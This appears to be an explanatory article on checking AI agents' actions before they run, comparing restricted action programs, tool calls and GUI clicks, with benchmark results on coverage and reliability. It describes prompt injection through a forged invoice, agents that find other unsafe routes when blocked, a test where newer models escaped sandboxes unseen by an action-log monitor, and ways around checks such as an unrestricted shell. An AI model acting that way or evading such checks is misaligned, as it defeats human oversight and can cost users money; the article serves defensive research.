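# Checking an AI agent's actions before they run: formal programs compared with clicks and keystrokes

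## Agent actions and the case for checking them before they run

An AI agent is a language model that acts on software in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next. People use agents to book travel, edit code, answer customers and move money. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides an agent system into four parts: the model, the environment it acts on, the person or institution that delegates the job, and the harness, which is the surrounding software that gives the model its tools, handles its credentials and can block actions.

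An agent's mistakes often matter more than a chatbot's because its actions change things. In *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents on desktop, phone and web software, one agent submitted the same bank transfer twice. Someone reading the log later could find the second transfer but might not get the money back. This makes it appealing to check actions before they run, using an old idea from programming-language research. The agent must write its intended actions in a language with an exact meaning, a machine checks the text against a set of rules, and the text runs only if it passes. How well this can work depends a good deal on the form the agent's actions take.

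### One request in four forms

Take the request "Pay the September invoice from Hartley Plumbing if it is under £500." A GUI agent, also called a computer-use agent, sees screenshots or a description of the page's structure and acts by mouse and keyboard. When it is ready to pay, its action may be this:

```
click(812, 440)
```

That line contains no reference to Hartley, an invoice or money. Whether it pays anyone depends on what is at that point on the screen when it runs.

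An agent with access to the bank's functions can make a tool call instead, which is a single request to a named function with typed arguments:

```
pay(payee="Hartley Plumbing", amount=480.00)
```

A machine can now compare the payee and the amount with a rule. But the call doesn't include the condition, because the model read the invoice and did the comparison itself. The call also doesn't show where the 480 came from, so that figure could be the August total.

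The agent could also write a shell command or ordinary Python:

```
text = open("invoices/hartley-september.txt").read()
total = float(text.split("Total: £")[1].split()[0])
if total < 500:
    requests.post(BANK, json={"to": "Hartley Plumbing", "amount": total})
```

A Python script makes the condition visible again, but it can also do anything else Python allows. A script just as short could read the user's saved passwords and send them to a stranger, and it could hide that step by assembling the name of a file or function while it runs.

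Finally, the agent can emit an action program, which is code in a language restricted enough for a machine to check it before it runs:

```
invoice = find_invoice(sender="Hartley Plumbing", month="2026-09")
if invoice.total < 500:
    pay(payee=address_book("Hartley Plumbing"), amount=invoice.total)
```

Suppose this language has no loops, no access to files or the network, and only a short list of operations. Then we can tell from the program's text alone that it makes at most one payment, that any payment goes to the Hartley in the user's address book, and that the amount is below £500 whatever the invoice contains.

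*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) makes much the same comparison, using an agent that compiles bibliographies and may include only entries from DBLP, a database of computer-science papers. With unrestricted code, the agent could invent an entry and write it straight to the file. A fixed set of tools prevented this, but the model then had to look through the entries one by one to find the earliest paper. In a typed, restricted language, the agent could sort and filter entries freely, and the type checker rejected any program that wrote an entry from outside DBLP.

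Code can be checked for its effects before it runs only if its operations have a fixed meaning. Many GUI agents already write their actions as code. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires agents to produce valid Python for pyautogui, a library that replays mouse movements and keystrokes, and lets them put clicks inside loops. A parser can confirm that `click(812, 440)` is well formed, and a type checker can confirm that both arguments are numbers, but neither check establishes whether the click will spend the user's money. `pay` transfers the stated amount to the stated payee wherever it appears, while the effect of `click` depends on what the software has placed under the pointer.

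A code edit can identify its target by position ("replace lines 40 to 52"), as a click does with screen coordinates, or by quoting the text to be replaced. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) applied 640 edits to 224 Python files both ways. When the file had shifted by one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files without raising an error. Edits that had to match the quoted text exactly either changed the right text or visibly failed. Althoubi did not test clicks.

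### What a check can do, and when

A policy is a rule written in a formal language that defines which actions are allowed in which circumstances. A policy for an agent that pays bills might allow payments only to payees in the address book, require the agent to ask the user before any payment of £500 or more, and forbid paying the same invoice twice.

A static check examines a program's text without running it, then accepts or rejects the program. It can settle the first two of those requirements for the Hartley program before anyone opens the invoice. It cannot settle the ban on double payment, because the program's text does not show whether the invoice has already been paid. That requires a runtime monitor, a component that intercepts each action just before it takes effect and allows or blocks it. The monitor can look up the payment history before deciding. An audit examines the record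 after the work is over.

Checks before, during and after execution each have limits. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found 15 that check before execution, 8 during it and 6 afterwards. Checking in advance can stop a plan before its first irreversible step, but it needs the complete plan. Monitoring during execution works for an agent that makes up its plan as it goes, but it cannot judge actions that the agent has not yet produced. An audit afterwards cannot prevent anything. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, argue for using all three, and the case of the double payment suggests they are right.

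Still, there are reasons to check the whole program and not just the next action. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, point out that an agent can read a secret in one step and send it away in a later one, while a permission rule approves each step separately. Asking the user to confirm risky steps does not help much either, since people tire of the prompts and stop reading them. Dantas and colleagues also report a study of agents that handle transactions, in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks finished both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The figures come from a single study and may not apply elsewhere, but the mechanism is plausible.

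A check is sound if it never accepts a program that breaks the policy. To be sound, a check must also reject some harmless programs, an error called false rejection. Suppose the agent's program splits Hartley's bill into labour and parts, tests that each is under £250, and pays the sum. The payment cannot reach £500, but a checker that looks only for a direct comparison between the amount and 500 will reject the program. A better checker would accept this program but wrongly reject some other harmless one.

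In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that this kind of improvement has no end, because in a language that can express any computation, every sound set of machine-checkable rules leaves out some safe program. One example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it would require proving the conjecture. A restricted language can avoid this limit by making such open-ended searches impossible to write, but it also rules out some programs people would want to run.

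Practical checks often give up soundness for coverage. Althoubi also built a static check for shell commands that tests their syntax, whether the named program exists, and whether it accepts the options given. Over 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Without the options test, it flagged no valid commands but caught only half of the errors. "Valid" here means only that a command is well formed, so a well-formed command to delete the wrong folder passes. The design also assumes that the agent makes mistakes but doesn't try to get around the check.

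### Attacks, and the tests that measure them

Besides making mistakes, an agent can be manipulated by a prompt injection, which is text or an image planted in material the agent reads to redirect what it does. A forged Hartley invoice might include an instruction to send the outstanding balance to a new account. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, attribute this weakness to the fact that language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to separate instructions from data.

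Vetting the user's request is not enough either, because an innocent request can lead to a harmful action that only a check on the action itself can catch. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested GUI agents on 300 tasks with innocent instructions, where the danger lay in the agent's surroundings or appeared only as it worked. In one kind of task, the user asks the agent to forward a document that contains confidential credentials. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from 2025, did something harmful in at least one of three attempts on 73.0% of the tasks.

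Three test suites supply much of the evidence about what agents can do and how well defences hold:

- OSWorld sets 369 tasks on a real desktop system, and a script inspects the state of the machine at the end. At release the best model completed 12.24% and people 72.36%. On the later OSWorld-Verified edition, *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports 93.5%. A harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 much longer tasks, of which the best agent at its release fully completed 20.6%.
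- WebArena does the same for websites. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system, with 812 tasks that they score by whether the agent reached the goal. Their best agent managed 14.41%; the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) cites a recent result of 73.6%.
- AgentDojo tests tool-using agents under prompt injection. It has 97 tasks in office work, team chat, travel and banking, and 629 security cases that pair a user's task with an attacker's goal. It scores separately whether the user got the job done and whether the attacker did.

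### The argument in six premises

The argument for action programs is that if agents must act through programs whose operations have fixed meanings, a machine can establish that an action obeys the rules before it runs. The people responsible then don't have to trust the model or watch every step. The argument rests on six premises. Each may be only partly true, and if any one fails, the conclusion is weaker, though not always in the same way.

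1. Programs can express enough of the work. A program can call only those functions that some developer has exposed. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, use the example of a calendar meeting, which takes one call if the calendar offers a suitable function and a series of clicks and form fields if it does not. Where Hartley's customer has a bank with only a website, the payment goes back to being a click. The guarantee then covers just the remaining work, and Zhu and Cai warn that the fallback can become a path around the controls.

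2. The program matches what the user meant. A program can obey every rule and pay the August invoice. The checker compares the program with the policy and not with the request, so a mistranslation passes unless it happens to break a rule. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept their meaning. If this premise fails, the policy still limits the damage, but a passed check is no sign that the agent is doing the right job.

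3. People can write the rules correctly. Barke and Murali imagine a rule under which an agent that has read an email may reply to the sender. The agent reads the email, leaks a password, and then replies. It has broken no rule, because nobody wrote one about passwords. Errors run in the other direction too: *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, can produce a rule that passes every structural test and still refuses calls that the written policy permits. With a faulty rule, the machine proves the wrong thing, and the proof looks no different from a good one.

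4. A checker can work out the program's effects from its text. This requires operations that do what their definitions say and a language simple enough to analyse, which is where typed programs come in. When the checker cannot follow a program, it has to refuse it and lose useful work, or let it through and give up soundness.

5. The checker can put bounds on data that nobody has read yet. The Hartley program is safe to approve in advance because the comparison with 500 limits the amount and the address book fixes the payee. If the program took the account number from the invoice as well, a forger could choose where the money goes, and the program's text would be the same in the honest case and the forged one. A request such as "do whatever Hartley's email asks" is worse still. Here approval covers only the outline of the action, and someone else's text fills in the rest.

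6. Nothing happens outside the checked program. In the system that Odersky and colleagues built, the agent's code can reach files, other programs and the network only through a single library, and the guarantee assumes that the compiler, the library and the software that runs the code all work correctly. Give the same agent an unrestricted shell alongside, or leave a hole in the library, and it can pay whom it likes. The check on the Hartley program would still be correct, but the money would have left by another route.

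## Why the effect of a click is hard to judge in advance

The call `click(812, 440)` from the Hartley example presses the mouse button at a spot 812 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 440 from the top. This may log the user in if the bank's login page is open, delete a payee if the list of saved payees is open, or open a hostile website if an advertisement is at that spot. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) give similar examples and conclude that rule writers can base a policy on a function such as `send_email(to, subject, body)`, but not on a click alone.

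Keystrokes are no easier to judge in advance. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) point out in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that a keystroke looks harmless as a command and takes effect on whichever element is in focus. Pressing Enter adds a line in a text editor and sends the message in many chat programs. A rule that bans clicks at (812, 440) would block many harmless clicks and would fail to block the payment as soon as someone resized the window.

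### From intention to mouse command

Suppose a user asks an agent to post a review of a kettle on a shop's website. The agent forms an intended action, "type the review into Description". It then has to find that box on the screen, a step that researchers call grounding. Finally it emits the mouse and keyboard commands:

```
click(640, 388)
write("Boils quickly, but the lid sticks.")
```

Any of these stages can fail even if the others succeed. The agent might decide to put the review in a box called "Message to seller", then locate that box and type correctly, and the review would reach the wrong reader. It might choose the right box but estimate its position 60 pixels too high, so that the text goes into the title. Or it might choose and locate the right box but type text containing a line break, which in some fields acts as the Enter key and submits the form before the agent has filled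 in the star rating.

For this reason, researchers who test GUI agents score these abilities separately. *GAIA* (2026), a paper on training models to judge GUI actions, reports one figure each for choosing the right type of action, clicking the right point, and getting the action and all its details right. In *GUI-360°* (2025), a click counts as accurate only if its coordinates fall inside the target's rectangle, whatever the agent said it was aiming at. The survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) notes that to type, the agent has to supply the text as well as the location.

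Choosing what to review is awkward because anyone can judge the sentence "type the review into Description", but the computer executes coordinates, which nobody can judge without the screenshot. With the screenshot, a reviewer can look up what is at (640, 388) and catch a grounding error. That is nearly enough for a text box, but for a button the reviewer still has to work out what pressing it will do.

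### The forward assessment problem

Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, call the difficulty of judging an action before it runs the forward assessment problem. A reviewer must predict the action's result and then decide whether that result serves the user's goal. They argue that this can be as hard as choosing the action, or harder. If the reviewer is another language model, it is also prone to the same mistakes as the agent. Their remedy, VeriSafe Agent, replaces the reviewer's judgement with logical conditions.

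A checkout button marked "Continue" can open an order summary in one online shop and charge the card in another. The two screens can be identical because the difference lies in code on the shop's server, which neither the agent nor the reviewer can read. Experience with similar shops helps them estimate which outcome is more likely, but they can confirm it only when the result appears on the screen, about a second after the click.

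Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), however, assume in *V-Droid* that checking an answer is usually much easier than producing one. They examined about 25,000 phone screens and found an average of around 20 interactive elements per screen, few enough for a model to score every possible action and choose the one with the highest score. After training on 110,000 samples, their verifier completed 59.5% of tasks in AndroidWorld, a test of agents on Android apps, compared with 54.3% for the best earlier agent.

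The result is good evidence that ranking actions is easier than inventing them, but weaker evidence about reviewing actions for safety. V-Droid's verifier estimates whether an action will help with the task, and the best of 20 options may still be one that nobody should take. The verifier also needed training to rank actions well. Without it, GPT-4 in the same role completed 34.5% of the tasks, and the small model that Dai and colleagues started from completed none.

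### Reviewing before the action or after it

After an action runs, a reviewer can see its effect on the screen instead of having to predict it. Lee and colleagues compared reviewing before and after actions run, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 300 phone instructions, half paired with a correct sequence of actions and half with a mismatched one. On the simpler instructions, which averaged 5.67 steps, the reviewer that saw the resulting screen did about as well as their logic-based system and better than the reviewer that judged in advance. On a harder set averaging 19.16 steps, the advance reviewer caught many of the errors but also raised false alarms on 60% of the correct runs.

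For most steps, it is sensible to act first and check the result afterwards. If the agent opens the wrong menu, it can close it again. But payments and sent messages often can't be undone, so checking afterwards, though more accurate, comes too late for the actions where accuracy matters most.

More recent critics, which are models trained to judge GUI actions, also tend to check actions after they run. *VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) presents a critic that compares the screenshots from before and after an action. It can detect, for example, that a click meant for "Order" has opened the "Share" window. Its F1 score, which falls if a critic misses cases or raises false alarms, was 84.6%, compared with 66.2% for a critic that used the same language model but worked from text. The critic can also score an action in advance if another model supplies a predicted screenshot, but Qian recommends waiting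 for the real one.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) compared two critics with human experts' labels on 200 steps. A critic that saw only the current screen agreed with the experts on 88.7% of steps, and one that judged the outcome from the next screen agreed on 90.6%, a difference of about four steps. This small gap doesn't show that judging a click in advance is nearly as reliable as judging it afterwards, because the first critic judged whether the action was a reasonable plan and the second judged whether it had worked. The experts who labelled plans had not seen the next screen either. If expert and critic both expected "Continue" to open a summary, they would count as agreeing even if it charged the card.

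The test sets have a related weakness. *OS-Oracle* (2025) covers phones, websites and desktops, and its human labels record whether an action advances the task, but forwarding a document full of credentials, as in the tasks of Ding and colleagues, would also advance the task. *Beyond Binary* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for typically labelling just one action per screen as right or wrong, which doesn't test whether a critic understands what the other buttons do. So a score near 90% shows that a critic can often recognise a sensible next step, but not that it can tell what a given click will cause.

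### Small errors over a long task

A reviewer with a good score per step can still do poorly over a whole task. If it wrongly rejects a correct step with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, a correct run of *n* steps gets through without a false alarm with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The lengths below are close to the averages for Lee and colleagues' two sets of instructions, followed by the length of their longest task.

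| Steps in the task | 1% false alarms per step | 5% per step | 10% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% pass | 74% pass | 53% pass |
| 19 | 83% pass | 38% pass | 14% pass |
| 40 | 67% pass | 13% pass | 1% pass |

If a reviewer wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, it will flag at least one step in 62% of correct 19-step runs. That is close to the 60% that Lee and colleagues observed, so their advance reviewer may have been fairly good at judging each step and still nearly useless over the whole task.

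Missed errors also build up, though more slowly. Suppose the agent makes a harmful mistake on 2% of steps and the reviewer misses one in ten of those mistakes. The chance that at least one mistake gets through is 3.7% over 19 steps and 7.7% over 40. A more lenient reviewer raises fewer false alarms but misses more of these mistakes.

Real errors aren't independent, since some tasks are harder than others, so the arithmetic is only a guide. An agent that has completed a task once may fail it the next time, so a supervisor who has watched one successful run still has reason to check the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, which leaves some 42% on which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes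 failed. Cosmetic changes to the screen could make an agent less reliable. With an unchanged screen, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2% of tasks in all three runs; when the researchers altered the screen's appearance for two of the three runs, that fell to 55.7%. Another model, Kimi 2.5, was hardly affected.

### What else a checker could use

A checker can identify what a click will hit without working from pixels. Operating systems and browsers provide an accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen intended mainly for screen readers, and a web page also has its own structure of nested elements. With either, a checker can translate `click(812, 440)` into a click on a button named "Confirm payment". A simple rule can then require approval for clicks on any button with "payment" in its name.

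But the page's developer chooses the name, and a button named "Next" can also submit a payment. The tree can also misrepresent the layout. Seip and colleagues describe web pages that leave visible elements out of the tree or list them under a different parent, so permission to use one part of a page also covers an element elsewhere. Some applications put only an empty placeholder in the tree for a region that the user can see.

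Another approach is to train a model to predict the next screen, then judge the prediction. *PrecogUI* (2026) does this for phones. Its predicted elements matched the real ones with an F1 score of 83.2%, and it relies on a further check after execution to catch what the prediction missed. It also assumes that successful actions tend to change the layout more, but in 8.6% of the transitions in its test data, the action was correct and the layout barely changed, for example when confirming a dialog. This is a safety problem because pressing OK on a payment may barely change the screen but move a lot of money. Filtering the network requests that a click triggers would avoid the need to judge the screen, though Foerster and colleagues doubt that this carries over from browsers to desktop software.

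### Screens that change before the click lands

All of this assumes that the screen stays the same while the agent decides. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured an average gap of 6.51 seconds (range 3.18 to 13.23) between the screenshot and the action for an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. Many websites load advertisements and banners in less time than that.

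Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a definition of the resulting error. Write *s*₁ for the state of the page when the agent looks at it, *s*₂ for its state when the action lands, and Bind(*a*, *s*) for the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The agent has a problem when

*s*₁ ≠ *s*₂ and Bind(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₂).

On the Forbes homepage, for instance, an ad can appear over an article just after the page loads, so a click meant for the article opens the advertiser's site. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites, and all ten failed on at least one type of page change.

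Agents that clicked by coordinates failed when the layout shifted. Midscene failed even though it also read the page's structure, because it still acted by coordinates. Agents that named the element they wanted often avoided the error. If the element had moved, the click followed it, and if it had gone, the action usually failed visibly. Althoubi found the same contrast between edits by line number and edits by quoted text.

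Naming the element to click does not help when the effect of clicking it changes. In one test, the user wants a ticket only if it costs at most $600. The agent reads a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before it clicks, and the "Buy" button stays in the same place. A program that reads the price in one call and buys in another can make the same mistake. A programmer can prevent this with a purchase function that takes a maximum price, if the shop offers one, but an ordinary "Buy" button provides no way to set that limit.

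Jiang and colleagues propose recording every relevant change to the page while the agent is deciding, and stopping the action if there has been any. This shortens the time in which the page can change unnoticed from seconds to around a tenth of a second. Some gap remains because browsers give outside programs no standard way to freeze a page. The rule is also strict, so a page with a ticking countdown would presumably trigger it repeatedly.

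### Screens that mix trusted and untrusted content

An email program's window contains buttons that its developers made and messages that anyone may have written. A screenshot turns both into pixels in one image, with nothing to mark which parts are untrusted. When an agent reads its email through a function call instead, the message arrives as a separate value, which the surrounding software can mark as untrusted before the model uses it. Seip and colleagues write that treating the whole screen as untrusted makes the agent useless, while trusting all of it lets an attacker's text in.

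Separating a page's trusted regions from its untrusted ones is hard. Seip and colleagues count a region as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. By that definition, the time shown above a forum post is user-generated, because the author decided when to post, but the word "created" beside it is not. Asking a language model to sort the regions is risky. In their test with Qwen3.8-27B, an earlier method meant to hide untrusted regions missed 44.1% of the untrusted free text.

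### Watching the agent instead

If single clicks are hard to judge, an overseer might look for signs of trouble across all the agent's actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, published results on this in December 2026. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) explain that the monitor is now often a language model too, which reviews the agent's tool calls and outputs, its written reasoning, or both. They found that many of the properties that make this monitoring work are weakening.

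In one experiment, researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor read only the record of their actions. Recent models escaped from the most weakly protected sandbox without setting off an alarm clearly more often than earlier models did, according to a news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) continues to treat monitors as a core safeguard. The experiment was not about clicks, but a tool call usually carries more information than a pair of coordinates, so a monitor with only a list of clicks would probably do worse.

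A person watching the screen could reduce much of this difficulty. Someone who can't read code can read "Pay £480.00 to Hartley Plumbing" above a "Confirm" button, and may understand it better than they would a program. Jiang and colleagues remark that people easily notice the sort of late-loading banner that catches agents out. Ding and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful on 82.4% of the tasks where the danger was in its surroundings, such as a phishing page or a pop-up, and on 62.4% of those where it arose from the agent's own steps. They note that the dangers in the surroundings are often the ones a person would find obvious. A human supervisor could therefore help most with the dangers the agent handles worst.

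At 6.5 seconds an action, a user supervising a 40-step task must watch continuously for more than four minutes and react before a click happens. The user might as well do the task themselves. Pausing for approval at each step gives the user time to decide, but it brings back the problem of people approving requests without reading them. It would be better to ask only before the few clicks that spend money or send something, but to identify those, a checker must know what a click will do before it happens.

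## How much agents can do through screens and through programs

Action programs are easier to check than clicks, but they are of little use if they can express only a small part of what people want done.

Agents used to do better with programs, which gave researchers a second reason to prefer them. An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions that software offers to other programs. In *Beyond Browsing* (2025), Song and colleagues gave agents API access to the WebArena sites. According to *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), these agents beat agents that could only browse, and agents with both did best. Studies from 2026 show more even results.

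### The same 440 tasks by screen and by command

Earlier comparisons of GUI and command-line agents often gave them different tasks and scored them differently. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave both kinds of agent the same goals, starting states and final checks on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, including LibreOffice, Audacity and Chrome. The GUI agents worked from screenshots alone. The command-line agents called commands from *CLI-Anything* (2026), a system that gives existing desktop applications a command-line interface. Their instructions forbade them to edit the files directly or write scripts to bypass the commands. They are a reasonable stand-in for agents that emit action programs, because both work from a fixed list of operations.

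The best GUI agent, using GPT-5.4, passed every check on 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent did so on 48.2%, although it used the stronger GPT-5.5. Each of the three models tested as both kinds of agent scored 24 to 35 points higher through the screen.

Zhou and colleagues then examined how much of the shortfall came from the commands. They found that the original commands could reliably produce the required result for only 37.6% of the checkpoints in the final checks. They had GPT-5.5 add or repair commands until all the checkpoints were reachable. The same agent then passed 69.3% of the tasks.

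| Kind of work | GUI agent | Command-line agent | Same agent, repaired commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 440 tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |
| Web browsing | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| CAD and 3D | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |

The paper calls the 69.3% a diagnostic upper bound because the repairs drew on the same checks that later scored the agent. A developer who writes commands for the public doesn't have those checks and must guess what people will ask for. The figure estimates how much missing commands reduced this agent's performance on these tasks, and may not apply to new tasks or applications.

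The two kinds of agent failed in different ways. One task was to draw a four-page diagram of a software system. The command-line agents created the pages, shapes and connectors directly, while the GUI agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram undrawn. Another task was to add four chapter labels to an audiobook. The GUI agents used Audacity's ordinary menu for this, but the commands available to the command-line agents could not reliably create a label track.

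Zhou and colleagues sampled 80 failed command-line runs and 80 failed GUI runs. They attributed 93.8% of the command-line failures to gaps in the commands, which either lacked an operation or did not behave as documented. They attributed 61.3% of the GUI failures to carrying out a sequence of steps wrongly and 38.7% to not finding the right control. Telling the GUI agent which menus to use made it about a fifth faster on 176 tasks but raised its success rate only from 59.7% to 60.2%.

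The 93.8% figure probably overstates how much better commands alone would help. If missing commands had been the only obstacle in those runs, adding them should have raised success to about 97%, but it reached only 69.3%. Many of the tasks must therefore have had a second difficulty that the missing commands had hidden. Zhou and colleagues point out that an agent may fail to pick and combine the right commands even when they exist.

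### Fixed tools, browsers and free-form code

Bechard and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow compared three kinds of agent on 729 business tasks. The tasks covered ServiceNow's own IT-support platform, the code-hosting system GitLab and the business-management system ERPNext. One agent used a browser, one called tools from a ready-made set, and one wrote its own code in a terminal to call the platforms' APIs. Across four models, the browser agent completed 69% to 80% of tasks, the terminal agent 73% to 79%, and the tool-calling agent 33% to 39%. For three of the models, the browser and terminal agents' completion rates were within about a percentage point of each other.

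Tool calls are the easiest of the three to check in advance, but the tool-calling agent did far worse than the others. This is a problem for the case for checking actions before they run, though the choice of tools seems to have mattered more than the restriction to tool calls. On ServiceNow, the agent had 83 narrow tools and completed under a fifth of the tasks. It came closest to the others on ERPNext, where it had only seven tools, but they could read and change any type of record. When Bechard and colleagues gave an agent a single tool that could send any request to the API, that agent closed nearly all of the gap.

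So agents may need a wide range of operations more than they need unrestricted Python. A general request tool is harder to check than `pay`, because the checker needs a description of what each address and field on the platform does. But the platform's developers can list and document the addresses and fields, which they can't do for every spot on a screen.

### When both interfaces offer the same operations

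Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, compared screens and APIs that offered the same operations, so differences in coverage could not affect the results. They built software for four research competitions, which involved navigating simulated buildings, selecting part of a 3D scan, and marking objects in video. The same models from Google's Gemini Flash series used both the screen and the API. Scores were within four points of each other on every task, and were higher through the screen on two of the four.

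They also cite ApprenticeBench, a benchmark from NeoCognition, as finding that the strongest agents now do at least as well through screens as through APIs. Clicking no longer seems to reduce a good agent's performance much. The four competition tasks could not test whether real software offers equivalent operations through both screens and APIs.

Agents that can run code still hold a small lead on OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the OSWorld team's official results as of 7 August 2026. An agent from Intelligence Indeed that can also run code led with 90.2%, and Claude Fable 5 came second with 86.0% using only the screen. The 93.5% from *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* is not among these results. A year earlier, the best entries scored 60.8% with code and 56.0% without, so both have gained about 30 points and the gap has hardly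 changed.

These entries use different models and surrounding software, so the four points can't be credited to code alone. Scoring errors also affect the results. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, mostly because the scoring script had rejected a valid solution. At that rate, about two of the 14 points that Claude Fable 5 lost would come from scoring errors. An agent can also score high on OSWorld and still get parts of its work wrong. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals, and Claude Opus 5 got 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

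### What decides coverage

Some features work only through the screen. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, and the terminal agent in Bechard and colleagues' study found an API address for this that looked right. The server reported success, but nothing happened, because the feature depends on cookies held by the browser. The browser agent switched users in two clicks. Bechard and colleagues also describe a drag-and-drop workflow editor, outside their benchmark, that has no public API.

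In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried, with help from language models, to write a command-line solution for every task in two Android phone benchmarks. They succeeded for 103 of 116 tasks in AndroidWorld and 101 of 117 in MobileWorld. The remaining tasks involved things like reading a receipt in a photo, drawing freehand or recording sound. A few of them needed a value that an app displays but doesn't expose in any other way, such as the total in a shopping cart.

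The figures of 88.8% and 86.3% probably overstate what agents can do in ordinary use. Gu and colleagues provided tools for querying the apps' databases and, in MobileWorld, for running commands on the servers behind the apps. Researchers can allow that on a test system, but a shop won't let customers run commands on its servers.

The benchmarks may also be unfair to programs, since their tasks come from what people already do by tapping. Gu and colleagues wrote 45 kinds of task that are awkward to do on a phone screen, such as finding out whether anyone sent a text during the day's meetings. Agents using commands completed 61% to 69% of them, and GUI agents completed 22% to 33%. The size of the gap means little, because the GUI agents used smaller models and the tasks were chosen to suit commands, but people do want answers to questions like these.

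Even where an API exists, the agent may not have the command it needs. When Bechard and colleagues' tool-calling agent was asked to order an iPad, it found the item in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket instead. A policy that allows support tickets would have permitted this action, even though it did not complete the order.

Hidden defaults cause subtler problems. When a person adds an object in a drawing program, the program gives it a name and an identifier. An agent that builds the same object by command may have to supply these itself, and Zhou and colleagues found agents producing files with the right structure but the wrong names. Field names can also mislead, so a policy written from them alone could get a rule backwards. In ERPNext, the name `so_required` suggests that setting it to 1 makes a sales order mandatory, but the terminal agent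 discovered that this setting allows invoices without one.

### Generating the missing interfaces

Much of this is ordinary unfinished software work, and agents can now do some of it. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) presents ANIS, a system that builds a command set for a desktop application by experimenting with the application. It collects candidate operations from the application's menus, its registered functions and the objects it can create. A language model writes a trial call for each one. ANIS runs the call, saves and reopens the file, and keeps the command only if its effect is still visible. Where possible, it pairs each command that changes a property with one that reads that property back.

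Building a command set took 17 to 36 hours per application. On 368 tasks in eight applications, an agent using the cheap model DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded on 72.3% with these commands, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. With the applications' own programming interfaces, it succeeded on 68.5%. ANIS later combined sequences that agents often repeated into single commands, such as one that lays out a printed map with its legend and scale bar, which raised success to 74.5%.

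Agents using commands made with CLI-Anything scored only 17.4% on the same tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute 98.7% of the failures to missing commands, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' findings. Zhou and colleagues chose applications that CLI-Anything already supported and dropped tasks that made sense in only one interface, which may partly explain why their command-line agent did so much better.

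ANIS did worse than the native interface in the 3D programs FreeCAD and Blender, where an operation often works only if the right objects already exist or are selected. In tests without the combined commands, the agent's success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3% when Wu and colleagues told it not to use reading commands.

ANIS reopens the file to confirm that a generated command has a lasting effect, but it doesn't establish what that effect is or that the command has no others. People writing a policy for a checker would need to know both. ANIS can also produce thousands of commands for one application, and somebody has to decide which of them an agent may use.

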